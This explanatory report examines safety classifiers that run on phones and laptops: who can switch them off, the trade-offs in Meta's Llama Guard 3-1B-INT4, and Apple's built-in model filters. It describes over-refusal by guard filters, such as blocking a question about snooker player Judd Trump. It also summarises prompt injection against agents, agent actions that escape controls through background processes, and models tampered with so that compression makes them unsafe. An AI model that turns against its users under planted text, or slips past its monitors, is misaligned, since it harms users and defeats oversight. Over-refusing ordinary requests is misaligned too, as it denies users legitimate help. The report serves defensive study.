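# Threat models for safety classifiers running on user-controlled devices

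## What a safety classifier on a phone or laptop does, and who can switch it off

A safety classifier is a model that labels content or actions as acceptable or not. It is separate from the system it checks, so a developer can add one to a chatbot, a messaging app or a photo gallery without rebuilding that system. On a phone, a classifier might blur a nude photograph from a stranger, warn that a message looks like a scam, or stop an AI assistant from paying the wrong person. Large online services run classifiers like these on their own servers, where users can't access them. Other classifiers run on the phone or laptop itself, and the person holding the device can often switch them off or delete them. The usefulness of such a classifier depends largely on who that person is and what they want from it.

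Engineers usually use the term "guard model" for a classifier that checks an AI assistant. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes an early example from Meta, a language model that sorts both the user's prompts and the assistant's replies into risk categories. Meta published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone could run a copy or change the categories.

A safety classifier usually computes a score before it assigns a label. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests Jev, a model that returns a probability for whatever judgment the developer specifies. Ordinary application code then acts on that probability, for example by blocking items that score above a threshold and letting the rest through. The developer's choice of threshold determines the classifier's recall, which is the share of unsafe items it catches, and its false positive rate, which is the share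 of harmless items it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. Neither figure is very informative alone, since a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless.

### Where the classifier sits

The simplest place for a guard is in front of the assistant, where it reads each request before the assistant starts to answer. The same guard, or another, can also check the answer before the user sees it. Checking answers takes more time and computation because, as the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) points out, the guard has to wait for the assistant's output and then process more data.

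An agent is an AI system that acts on the user's behalf by tapping through apps or calling software tools. These actions need checks as well, because they can cause much of the harm an agent can do, such as transferring money to the wrong account or forwarding a private message to a stranger. *EffGen* (2026) describes a framework for running agents on small models. In each step, the framework allows checks on the input, before and after a tool call, and on the output. One of its built-in checks strips personal data out of a tool's results before the agent reads them.

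*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a guard that sits between a phone agent and the touchscreen. Before each tap, the guard receives the user's original request, the current screen, the proposed action, up to three earlier steps and a running record of what the user has authorised. It then judges whether the action itself would break that authorisation and whether to block it. The guard intercepted 76.2% of 210 test runs that ended in a violation. It stepped in too early 5.2% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the same underlying model without the special training.

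A guard on a laptop can only check what passes through it, so even a working and very accurate one has no effect on an action that takes another route. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can turn into an effect on a computer, from ordinary tool calls to background processes that keep running after the call has finished, and compares them with eight arrangements of controls. Five of the routes escaped every arrangement except the one inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The test runs covered only four of the 15 routes, so most of the comparison is an analysis of designs and not a measurement.

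### Why makers run it on the device

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI on phones, gives the usual reasons for running a model locally: sensitive data stay on the device, there is no round trip to a server, and the feature works without a connection.

Privacy is the most important of these for a safety classifier because of what the classifier has to read. A server that screened people's pictures for nudity would have to receive the nude pictures. A guard on a phone agent has to read every screen the agent passes through, and Zhang and colleagues list payments, messages and medical records among the things that cloud-based guards send to a provider. The privacy gain is smaller if the agent itself runs in the cloud, since the same screens go there anyway.

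Reducing delay is a weaker argument for running a guard on the device, at least for guards that have to interpret a whole screen. A compressed version of the guard that Zhang and colleagues built took a median of 4.7 seconds per verdict on a Snapdragon 8 Elite phone chip. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash took 5.1 seconds to do the same job from the cloud, which is too small a difference to decide the choice between them.

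Running the classifier on the device also has drawbacks. A phone has room only for a small model with a short memory, which is why the guard in *MobileGrail* needs its running record. The model's file is also stored on hardware that the model's maker does not control, so an attacker can extract it and study how to defeat the model on other people's devices.

### Whom it protects, and from whom

A threat model is a statement of whom a safeguard protects, from whom, what that adversary can do, and what counts as failure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence itself, because without one, a claim that the defence works is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. "This filter blocks harmful images" is such a claim. A testable version would be that the filter protects the recipient of a message from a stranger who can send any picture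 but cannot touch the recipient's phone, and that the filter has failed if a nude picture appears unblurred.

The party named in the first slot matters a lot. In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) ran one safety system for agents on two sets of tests. In the first, somebody uses the agent to commit crimes against third parties, and the system caught all 176 harmful cases with no false alarms. In the second, planted text turns the agent against the people it works for, and the system caught only 4 of 27 cases (14.8%). The second sample is small, and Zhang and Jiang attribute the gap mainly to hand-written rules that did not carry over to the second set's tools, since a general-purpose language model scored about the same on both sets (62.7% and 59.3%). Still, a buyer who saw only the first result could not have predicted the second.

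The adversary's powers matter as much. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the world, cautions that attack success rates are not comparable across threat models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attackers by what they can control. Attackers with query access can send requests to the system, those with resource control can alter a web page or document that the system will later read, and those with model control can change the model's parameters, which anyone can do once the weights are public. The simplest power people have over software on their own devices is not to run it, and none of these categories quite covers that.

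The people involved are easy to mix up, partly because writers use the same words for different ones. Zhang and Jiang's "owner", for example, is the organisation that deploys an agent. Here, the owner is the person with full control of the device, including the right to install and remove software. A child or an employee may use a device that somebody else manages, and a stranger may send content to the device. The deployer is the company or developer that builds a product on someone else's model and is responsible for what the product does. The owner may also harm an outsider, such as a classmate whose face ends up in a fake nude or the target of a scam.

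The switch-holder is whoever can turn the classifier off in practice. This can be the user, a parent, an app developer or the maker of the system. It may be someone other than the person the classifier protects or the person it is meant to stop.

### The layers of control

*The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019), a Google paper later updated for Android 11, gives the clearest published account of who may do what on a phone. The model's central rule is that an action goes ahead only if the user, the app's developer and the platform all consent. Consent here is more technical than legal. Users give it through their choices on the screen, developers through the code they sign, and the platform through what its code permits.

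By this rule, a classifier from one company that reads the data of another company's app needs the agreement of every party in the model. The rule doesn't require the agreement of outsiders such as the classmate, whose interests count only as far as the developer or the platform chooses to act on them or the law requires it. The model has room for such a legal obligation, since Mayrhofer and colleagues list enforcing regulatory requirements among the platform's jobs.

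In practice, control over the classifier comes in layers. The top layer is a switch in the app's settings, which anyone holding the unlocked phone can change unless a password protects that menu. That person is usually the owner, but could also be an abusive partner. Mayrhofer and colleagues count an unlocked device in the hands of another authorised user among the threats to Android, and their examples include abuse by an intimate partner.

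The next layer is the app package, which the developer signs. The signature prevents anyone else, including the app store, from removing or replacing code in an installed app. A developer who builds a classifier into an app and offers no off switch therefore has real control over whether it runs inside that app. Users can still remove the app, and Android lets them install apps from any source, so they may be able to find a similar app without the classifier.

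A classifier can also be part of the operating system, in which case the system's maker controls it. Android's Verified Boot checks the system's files against cryptographic signatures as the phone starts and runs, and detects any change to them. A factory reset erases the user's apps and data but leaves the protected system in place, so it would remove a classifier the user had installed as an app but not one built into the system. If the maker has put a switch for the classifier in the settings menu, whoever is holding the phone can turn it off despite these protections.

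The boot firmware, which sits beneath the operating system, decides which operating system may start. The manufacturer decides when building the device's software whether the owner can ever unlock the firmware, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Lock and unlock the bootloader*. When a phone's firmware is locked, it starts only a properly signed system, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Device state*. When it is unlocked, it displays a warning and then starts whatever system is there. Switching between the two states erases the user's data.

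An owner who unlocks a phone's bootloader can replace the system, including the classifier. *What is the bootloader?*, e Foundation's guide for people who install an alternative version of Android, lists weaker guarantees for disk encryption as one drawback. Some apps also won't run on an unlocked phone. They can detect one because the phone's secure hardware will supply a signed report on whether the device is locked, which an app can pass to its own server. A deployer can therefore withhold its service from phones with altered software, but it can't control what else the owner does with them. A locked phone doesn't always run the manufacturer's system either, since e Foundation also describes locking a phone again under its own signing key.

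On laptops, control over a classifier depends mainly on who has the administrator account. Mayrhofer and colleagues contrast Android with most desktop systems, where by default a program runs with all the rights of the person who started it and the user's account has unfiltered access to all data. An owner with the administrator password can remove almost any classifier. If a school or an employer keeps the password, it decides whether the classifier can be switched off. Android's counterpart is the device policy controller, an app through which an organisation sets rules for a device. Android then requires consent through this app in addition to the usual consents. If the organisation manages only a work profile, a separate part of the phone, the personal side and any classifier there would be outside its control.

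### Four kinds of harm

Accidental harm is harmful output or action that the user did not seek, such as when the assistant books the wrong flight or gives a dangerous answer to an innocent question. There is no adversary, and the user would welcome a safety check.

Injected content is text or images from a third party that carry instructions meant to redirect an AI assistant. Vassilev and colleagues explain that it works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so the model can treat a sentence hidden in a web page as a command. The attacker usually has only resource control. They cannot switch off the classifier on the victim's phone, and the victim has no wish to switch it off.

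Misuse means the user is the source of the harm. In opportunistic misuse, the user will try an easy route but won't go to the trouble of removing a safeguard. In determined misuse, the user is willing to spend time and skill removing or avoiding it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws a similar distinction for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. It says many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove the safeguards, but highly motivated users are a concern.

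These cases differ in whether the person who can switch the classifier off wants it on. That person normally does when the threat is accidental harm or injected content, so the classifier can be judged by how well it works, like any other safety feature. An owner determined to misuse the device wants it off, so its accuracy has little effect on the outcome. The outcome also depends on whether the person misusing the device controls the switch. If a parent controls it, the classifier stays on even when a teenager is determined to get around it, at least until the teenager finds a way past the parent's control or borrows another phone.

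Opportunistic misuse by an owner is the awkward case because small design details may decide whether the classifier stays on. This owner would slightly prefer it off but, by definition, won't make much effort to disable it. They can easily use a switch on the first page of the settings, but disabling a classifier that comes with the app and has no switch takes more effort than they will make.

### How many harms a classifier stops

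A short expression puts these considerations together:

harms stopped = attempts × share of attempts on which the classifier still runs × recall

An attempt here is any occasion that would lead to harm if nothing intervened, including an accident. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 attempts, a classifier with a recall of 0.9 stops 1,000 × 0.98 × 0.9 = 882 if 98% of the attempts take place on devices where it is still on. If only 2% do, because the people making the attempts have mostly switched it off, it stops 18.

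If the maker spends a year improving the model and raises recall to 0.99, the number of harms stopped rises from 882 to about 970 where 98% of users leave the classifier on. Where only 2% do, it rises from 18 to about 20, and a perfect classifier would also stop 20. In that second case, getting one more user in a hundred to leave the old model on would have stopped nine more harms, several times the gain from the year's work. A developer who publishes a recall figure has reported only one of the three factors, the one that matters least for misuse by owners.

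The middle factor falls when people switch the classifier off, delete the app or replace the system, and also when an action takes one of the routes that Toyoda and colleagues found outside a control's reach. The last factor, recall, is hard to estimate because developers measure it on a test set, and the attempts that remain after some people have switched the classifier off may be easier or harder to catch than the test items. Attackers who adapt will lower recall. Blocking an attempt also doesn't always prevent harm, because the person may move to another app or device that has no such check.

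The false positive rate affects the share, although it does not appear in the expression. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a phone checks 300 harmless messages a week at a false positive rate of 1%. Its owner gets three false warnings a week. If a real scam arrives once a month, nearly every warning the owner sees is wrong. Mayrhofer and colleagues cite over-prompting as a reason people stop taking in the prompts on their phones, and some of those people will look for a way to turn the classifier off. A maker who lowers the threshold to catch more harms can therefore end up stopping fewer. For example, if recall rises from 0.9 to 0.95 but the extra false alarms cut the share from 98% to 90%, the classifier stops 855 harms instead of 882.

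## A guard model offered to app developers: Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4

Meta made one of the early guard models built for phones. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Delpierre Coudert and colleagues, November 2024) describes it as a compact version of Llama Guard that runs on the main processor of an ordinary Android phone. The "1B" and "INT4" in its name mean that it has about a billion parameters, each stored as a 4-bit integer.

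Meta offers the model to developers, who can build it into an app alongside whatever assistant the app uses. The developer is usually also the deployer, and so is responsible if the assistant tells a customer to double a dose of medicine. The licence on Meta's model card, *Llama-Guard-3-1B*, provides the model "as is" and leaves the risks with whoever uses it. The guard protects ordinary users from harmful answers and the deployer from the consequences of giving them. There is usually no adversary, and the guard fails if a harmful answer reaches someone who wasn't looking for one.

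The app developer decides whether the guard runs. An app works without the few lines of code that call it, and Meta cannot make anyone include them, whereas Apple's on-device model comes with filters that developers cannot skip. Developers can also keep the guard but narrow what it checks. It sorts unsafe content into 13 categories, and developers can exclude any of them with one setting. The sample code on the model card excludes "specialized advice", which covers medical, legal and financial advice as well as assurances that something dangerous is safe. A health app would have good reason to exclude this category too, since nearly every useful answer it gives is medical advice, but it is also the category closest to accidental harm.

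### How Meta shrank the model

Meta started from Llama 3.2 1B, a small general-purpose language model, and cut the parts that contributed least. To find these parts, its engineers ran about 1,000 batches of text through the model and scored each layer by its importance to the result and each neuron inside the layers by how strongly it responded. They kept 12 layers with 6,400 neurons each, which left 1,123 million parameters.

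Pruning damages a model, so Meta then trained the pruned model by distillation, with the much larger Llama Guard 3-8B as the teacher. In distillation, the small model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns and not just its final labels. This lets it learn the difference between a message that the teacher rates 55% likely to be unsafe and one it rates at 99%. Meta credits distillation with a substantial improvement, but the small guard also tends to pick up the teacher's mistakes this way.

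The next reduction in size is specific to guards. A language model's output layer scores every token, or fragment of text, that the model could write next, and this model had about 128,000 tokens. A guard writes only "safe" or "unsafe" and some category codes, for which 20 tokens are enough. Dropping the others reduced the output layer from 262.6 million parameters to about 41,000 and left the verdicts unchanged.

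That leaves roughly 860 million parameters. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, they take up about 430 MB, close to the 440 MB that Fedorov and colleagues report for the finished model. Before the last two steps, at the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model would have needed about 2.2 GB.

On a phone, the guard produces at least 30 tokens a second, and its first token arrives within 2.5 seconds. The delay before the first token matters more, because a verdict is only a few tokens long and nearly all of the wait comes from processing the conversation. An app that checks both the question and the answer could add up to five seconds to each exchange. A guard that has to approve every tap an agent makes would repeat the delay many times in a single task.

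### F1 and the published scores

Developers of guards usually report a score called F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are unsafe:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 lies closer to the lower of precision and recall. A guard with perfect precision that catches only half of the unsafe items gets an F1 of 0.67, while a simple average would be 0.75. F1 does not show which kind of error a guard makes, so Meta publishes the false positive rate beside it.

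| Test | Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4: F1, false positive rate | Llama Guard 3-8B: F1, false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.904, 8.4% | 0.939, 4.0% |
| German | 0.835, 14.5% | 0.877, 3.2% |
| Hindi | 0.782, 10.4% (paper); 0.564, 11.4% (model card) | 0.871, 5.0% |
| XSTest | 0.737, 15.2% | 0.884, 4.4% |

In English, the compressed guard has a slightly lower F1 than the larger guard but raises more than twice as many false alarms. In German, its F1 looks fine, but its false positive rate is four and a half times that of the larger guard. On XSTest, a prompt set that includes many harmless prompts containing alarming words, the compressed guard flags about one harmless prompt in seven.

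The paper and the model card give Hindi scores for the same model that differ by more than rounding could explain. Recall can be calculated from F1, the false positive rate and the share of test items that are unsafe. If half the items were unsafe, the compressed guard's recall would be about 89% in English, while in Hindi it would be 71% by the paper's figures and 44% by the model card's. A developer with Hindi-speaking users would have to run their own test, which Meta recommends to everyone before deployment.

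Small guards seem particularly weak in this respect. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports that when researchers translated users' requests, every significant loss of recall occurred in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while guards of 12 billion and above only became more prone to false alarms. This was a tendency rather than a rule, since some of the small guards also became more prone to false alarms.

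All the scores in the table except those on XSTest come from Meta's internal tests, which follow the same list of hazards that Meta trained the guard on. Meta acknowledges that a guard should do better on a test that matches its own policy. This may partly explain why GPT-4, which got the list but no special training, scored only 0.805 in English.

### 8,400 false alarms

Suppose an app's users send 100,000 harmless messages in English. At a false positive rate of 8.4%, the compressed guard flags 8,400 of them. The 8B version would flag 4,000, but takes up about 4 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, roughly nine times as much as the small one. The extra 4,400 false alarms are one drawback of using a guard small enough to fit on a phone.

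How bad this looks to the developer depends on the share of messages that are unsafe. In ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from a public chatbot demo, about 7% are toxic. At that rate, a guard with 89% recall would flag about 6,200 of 100,000 messages correctly and 7,800 wrongly. If a recipe app saw one unsafe message in a thousand, which is plausible, the guard would flag about 90 correctly and 8,400 wrongly. The real number of false flags could be lower, because people who build safety tests tend to choose harmless items that look suspicious, and most recipe questions don't look suspicious.

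At 8.4%, a user who sends 20 harmless messages a day will have between one and two of them wrongly refused. The user will complain to the developer or move to another app. Users whom the guard protects from a dangerous answer never see that answer, so they don't know the guard helped them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, observes in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* that "a guardrail adds no feature a user asked for". The developer therefore sees the complaints, the extra 440 MB and the delay, but has to take the benefit largely on trust, which makes it tempting to remove the guard. Users face the same temptation if the app's settings let them turn it off.

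A developer's decision also affects many more people than a user's. If an annoyed user switches off a classifier, only that person loses its protection, but if the developer removes it in an update, it no longer runs on any attempt in that app, even for users who never had a false alarm.

Outside tests support the finding that the small guard flags too much harmless content. Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, gave guards 600 harmless prompts, many of which resembled violations. Llama Guard 3-1B flagged 11.5% of them and the 8B version 4.8%. On the three test sets in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which introduces a competing guard, the 1B version flagged 9%, 13% and 18% of the harmless items, against 2%, 8% and 1% for the 8B version. But the 1B version also missed fewer of the harmful items,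 at 32%, 27% and 51%, against 43%, 38% and 66% for the 8B version.

This suggests that the small guard is more ready to flag content, as well as worse at telling safe content from unsafe. A developer can correct for the readiness to flag by acting only when the guard assigns a high probability to "unsafe". This would lose some recall, but it is still better than removing the guard.

Fedorov and colleagues warn that adversarial inputs could bypass the guard or change what it does. Ordinary users, whom the guard is meant to protect, don't write such inputs, so the weakness matters mainly to developers who hope the guard will also stop people determined to misuse the assistant.

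### Cheaper guards, and doing without one

Meta's next guard model, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters and checks images as well as text. It was released in April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025). In *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Meta presents it as a replacement for the 8B version and says the 1B version "still holds value" on phones and similar devices. Despite its larger size, Llama Guard 4 flagged 24% of harmless items on one of the sets in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, nearly twice the share that the 1B version flagged.

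In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker Qualcomm tried to remove the separate guard because of the memory and computation it uses. When they paired a one-billion-parameter Llama model with Llama Guard 3-1B, memory use doubled and computation rose from 2.1 to 4.6 billion operations per token. The share of safe responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 71% to 99%.

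Their alternative is a soft prompt, a sequence of about 100 learned vectors that the app inserts before each user's request. The vectors don't correspond to actual words, and the user never sees them. Training pushes the assistant to give its normal answer where the guard would have approved it, and a fixed refusal where the guard would have blocked it. The soft prompt adds less than 1% to memory and less than 10% to computation, and it avoids the delay of waiting for a full answer before a second model can start reading it.

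Alfarra and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the imitation can differ from the guarded pair. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two systems assign to the same set of responses. For any score between −1 and 1, the two systems' average scores differ by at most twice that distance, so a distance of 0.02 would limit the gap to 0.04. The bound compares the assistant only with the guarded pair, so if Llama Guard wrongly approves an answer, a perfect imitation will give that answer too.

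The soft prompts recovered part of the guard's benefit. They improved safety on HarmBench by 20% for two of the four assistants tested, and by a little over 5% on prompts written to get around safeguards. These results were judged by Llama Guard 3-8B, which was used to train the guard that in turn was used to train the soft prompts, so the judge may miss some of the same unsafe responses. On a Snapdragon phone, the assistant solved 48.5% of school maths problems with one training method and 45.1% with another, down from 52.5%. Alfarra and colleagues call the loss of usefulness minimal, but the drop to 45.1% seems larger than that.

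A soft prompt also gives the deployer less control than a guard model. It produces no separate verdict to record, and the deployer cannot exclude a category or raise a threshold if users complain. The developer can leave out the soft prompt's vectors as easily as a guard model.

Other researchers have kept the separate classifier but made it far smaller. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used Llama Guard 3-8B to label about 97,000 prompts, then trained a range of small models on the labels. One with 66 million parameters took about 24 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary desktop processor. It caught 77.1% of harmful prompts and flagged 10.3% of harmless ones. A model with half a billion parameters took about 128 milliseconds in compressed form. Before compression, it caught 70.8% of harmful prompts and flagged 3.8% of harmless ones, close to Llama Guard 3-8B's 73.6% and 4.8%.

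So roughly a quarter of the harmful prompts passed every one of these models, including the teacher. Recall was lowest for harmful advice, at about 14% regardless of model size. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the category's definition, because bad advice often doesn't read as harmful on its own. For a deployer mainly worried about dangerous answers to innocent questions, this gap is more serious than the overall average suggests.

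Even simpler classifiers, which work from the frequency of words and letter sequences, do well only on familiar material. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta et al., 2026) found that the best of them matched a much larger model at about a fifth of the cost when the test attacks came from the same sources as the training data. On attacks from new sources, its F1 fell below 0.43. A phone that ran this classifier and consulted a bigger model only when the classifier was unsure would have missed most of the unfamiliar attacks, because the classifier was confidently wrong about 72% of them.

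*GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard model with 0.3 billion parameters, less than a third the size of Meta's phone guard. It came within 1.7 F1 points of the best guard at judging prompts and responded up to 16.6 times faster than guards built on large language models.

### An unsafe model installed unawares

With Llama Guard, a developer chooses both the assistant and the guard. People can also download a small open-weight model and chat with it on their phones, with no deployer checking what they have installed. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who tampers with such a model so that it behaves well at full precision but becomes unsafe when compressed to fit on a phone. The attacker republishes the model, and users install it without knowing that its safeguards are gone.

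LiteLMGuard is a 15-million-parameter classifier that classifies each prompt by whether the model should answer it. It is independent of the model, which is essential because the model may be compromised. Nakka and colleagues ran it with seven small models, three of which had answered more than 80% of plainly harmful requests without a guard. On average, it cut unsafe responses by at least 87%. The delay was about 135 milliseconds across three phones, the oldest of which was a Samsung S21.

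They also report 94% filtering accuracy, but both test sets behind that figure contain only harmful instructions, so it measures recall and not false positives. The only false positive rate they give, 2.9%, comes from the dataset they built to train the classifier, where one would expect it to do best.

Their threat model covers two situations that need different safeguards. A user who has installed a bad model by accident would want the guard, and it can protect them. In Nakka and colleagues' scenario, however, the same user notices that the model refuses nothing, starts asking for harmful information and gradually becomes an adversary. That user controls the phone and can install a chat app without the guard. The 87% applies to people who leave LiteLMGuard running, and the experiment could not measure how many would.

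### Checks that the deployer configures

Deployers who run a small model on their own hardware can add several checks around it. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026), a paper from the University of Texas at Austin and the chip maker AMD, describes one such system, which screens requests, classifies what the user wants, looks up supporting documents and inspects the answer before release. The deployer sets the rules and thresholds in a configuration separate from the model, and the system logs the reason for each decision.

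In a test with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, SafeShield blocked 88.0% of the harmful ones and allowed 89.5% of the harmless ones. The 4-billion-parameter model alone refused 69.0% of the harmful prompts and allowed 98.5% of the harmless ones. SafeShield's checks therefore stopped 38 more harmful prompts and blocked 18 more harmless ones, which most deployers would accept. At the same rates, if only 7% of 1,000 messages were harmful, the checks would stop about 13 more harmful messages and block about 84 more harmless ones.

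Zhou and colleagues also measured what happens when a deployer screens requests but still passes the rejected ones to the model. The share of harmful requests that the system stopped fell from 81.5% to 54.0%. A company could say that its product has a safety classifier whether or not the product blocks rejected requests.

### Comparing current guards

Developers can consult many comparisons of guard models, but those who produce the comparisons often have an interest in the outcome. Artificial Analysis published one in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards tested, and states that it carried out the analysis independently. It ran each guard on the same 7,232 prompts and averaged F1 over three public test sets. It timed most of them on data-centre chips, so the speeds are of little help to someone building for a phone. The comparison includes the 8B and 12B versions of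 Llama Guard but not the 1B version.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) shows how differently guards of similar size can behave. Averaged over several benchmarks, Llama Guard 3-8B flagged 4.8% of harmless items and missed 34.5% of harmful ones. Google's ShieldGemma flagged only 3.8% of harmless items but missed half of the harmful ones. WildGuard missed only 10.9% of harmful items but flagged 13.1% of harmless ones. A consumer chat app might prefer Llama Guard 3-8B, while a children's service might prefer WildGuard. General-purpose language models flagged about a third of the harmless items.

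How much a guard detects depends partly on its base model. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guards, found that those built on Alibaba's Qwen models generally detected more unsafe content than guards of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. False positives also matter to a deployer, because guards with nearly the same F1 can differ by a factor of two in how often they flag harmless items. *Exstill* (2026), which tested its own guards, reports that its 4-billion-parameter model came within one F1 point of Qwen3Guard-4B but flagged less than half as many harmless items. Its false positive rate was 9.8%, against 17.8% to 29.2% for two Qwen3Guard models and one from OpenAI. These rates come from different test items than Meta's 8.4%, so they don't show that guards have become worse since 2024.

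## Filters built into the operating system: Apple's on-device model

Since 2025, Apple has let other companies' apps use the language model behind Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for iPhones, iPads and Macs. The model comes with filters that Apple trained and runs, so developers have less choice than they do with Llama Guard, which they can add to an app and later remove.

Apps reach the model through the Foundation Models framework, a programming interface in the operating system. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's technical report, the first version had about 3 billion parameters, which Apple compressed to 2 bits each. Apple recommends the model for tasks such as summarising text or holding a short dialogue, not as a general chatbot. The model is part of the operating system, so apps don't have to include a copy, and developers pay nothing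 to use it.

### What happens to a request

An app opens a session and gives the model the developer's instructions. A diary app, for example, might tell the model to ask people about their day. The app then sends prompts, which can contain whatever the user types. The model can also call tools, which are functions the developer has written to look something up or carry out an action.

Apple calls its filters "guardrails". They check the instructions, prompts and tool calls before the model acts on them, as an Apple engineer explains in the developer talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025). They also check the model's output, which gives them a second chance to stop harmful text if a request was worded to get past the first check. The filters are trained models, and Apple (2025) describes training them separately on data in each supported language in an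 overview of its models.

When a filter flags something, the app receives an error instead of a reply. In the forum thread *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, an Apple engineer explains that the error means the prompt might contain "sensitive or unsafe content", and suggests removing sensitive words or adding detail. The developer has to decide what the user sees. In the talk, Apple advises developers to ignore the error if the app was generating something the user didn't ask for, and otherwise to tell the user that the app can't process the request or to offer an alternative.

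The model can also refuse a request that the filters have passed, because Apple trained it to be cautious. The two kinds of refusal look much the same to a user, but developers can adjust only one of them.

### The permissive setting

Developers can relax the filters in one way, through a framework setting called "permissive content transformations". It is meant for apps that rework existing text, such as a news reader that summarises articles. The default filters may block a summary of a murder trial, for example, because it has to mention the murder.

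In the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, an Apple employee who wrote the company's guide to the subject describes the setting as a way to turn the guardrails off. The employee adds that it is only appropriate in some cases and that the model may still refuse. Developers can't remove the filters, but they can use the model without them through an exception that Apple wrote into the interface.

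The exception works only when the app asks for ordinary text, not when it uses guided generation, in which the app asks the model to fill in a fixed set of fields, such as a name and a date of birth. The task seems to matter less than the form of the output. One developer used the setting to answer questions about snooker players, and it worked even though the task didn't really involve transforming existing text.

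### Whom the filters protect

This design suits a threat model in which the user and the deployer both want the filters on. Like Llama Guard, the filters protect users from harmful output they didn't ask for, and deployers from having their app produce it. An adversary may plant instructions in a web page or an email that the app later passes to the model. The protection also fails if the planted text makes the model abandon the developer's instructions.

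The filters prevent only some accidental harm, because they detect sensitive content and many harmful answers contain none. Apple gives the example of an app that invents bagel flavours, some of which contain nuts. The filters are not meant to block recipes with nuts, so Apple suggests that the developer display an allergy warning or let people enter their dietary restrictions. Apple also tells developers not to rely on the model for facts and says they remain responsible for what their apps do.

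Injected content poses a similar difficulty, because an email that tells an assistant to forward the user's messages to a stranger may contain nothing violent or sexual. Apple's main defence is to train the model to follow instructions over prompts. Apple therefore warns developers never to put text from users or other untrusted sources into the instructions. Following this advice gives the model some way to distinguish the app's commands from a stranger's, although the Apple engineer who recommends safety instructions in the talk also says they are "not bulletproof".

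*A First Look* (2025), by the security firm CyCraft, tested 196 injected instructions on a MacBook Pro running the first beta of macOS 26 in June 2025. Apple's model and its filters together blocked 138 of them (70.4%). Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model of similar size, blocked 69.5%, and Llama 3.2 3B blocked 55.1%. When CyCraft capitalized the key words of the safety instructions, as Apple recommends, the figure for Apple's model rose to 76.0%.

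The filters did much better against requests for harmful content. On 2,280 prompts written to elicit such content, Apple's system averaged 99.5 out of 100, compared with 92.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. The filters stopped most of the prompts before the model produced anything. In a separate exercise with 50 harmful requests, persistent attempts to bypass the safeguards produced potentially useful technical detail in 13 cases.

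The difference between the two results is what one would expect from filters that look for harmful content, but it isn't proof, because CyCraft did not count the filters' blocks separately from the model's in the injection test. The attacks in that test also came in the user's prompt, not in a web page or email that an app had fetched. Apple has replaced the model twice since then, so the 70.4% shouldn't be read as the current rate.

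### Who holds the switch

App developers control whether Llama Guard runs, but Apple keeps most of the control over its own filters. It decides what they block, when they change and which exceptions exist. Developers have limited control through the permissive setting, and users have none unless a developer gives them a control in the app.

Developers have less to gain by dropping safety checks when the filters are built into the operating system. A developer can remove Llama Guard and keep the app's assistant, but avoiding Apple's default filters means qualifying for the permissive setting or finding another model, which will either cost money to run on a server or take up space on the phone. Some developers who would have deleted an optional guard after the first complaints will keep Apple's filters because removing them is more trouble.

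Apple's arrangement should also hold up better against opportunistic misuse, since users can't turn the filters off in the settings menu. The filters should run on close to 100% of misuse attempts as long as people stay with apps that use Apple's model with its default settings.

However, a Mac owner who writes a short program is both the user and the developer, and can choose the permissive setting as any other developer can. Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) introduces a command for using the model from the Mac's terminal and a package for calling it from Python code.

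### The snooker player and other false alarms

In 2026, a developer of a snooker app posted a complaint titled *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* about the test version of iOS 27. The app uses verified data from the developer's server to answer questions about professional players. When someone asked about Judd Trump, a well-known player, the filters blocked the request, presumably because of his surname.

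The permissive setting fixed the problem for ordinary text answers. But the developer wanted the model to fill in a player card with a name, nationality and date of birth. That requires guided generation, where the filters blocked the request again. The developer can't add an exception for a snooker player named Trump. With their own guard, they could have quickly added one or raised the threshold.

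Developers have reported many cases like this since the framework appeared. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, which began during the iOS 26 beta, the developer of a news reader found that the filters rejected mainstream political articles, and someone building a camping assistant said the filters blocked more than half of their prompts, including questions about purifying water. For a while, the filters blocked "What is the capital of France?" but allowed the same question about Gondor, a country in *The Lord of the Rings*.

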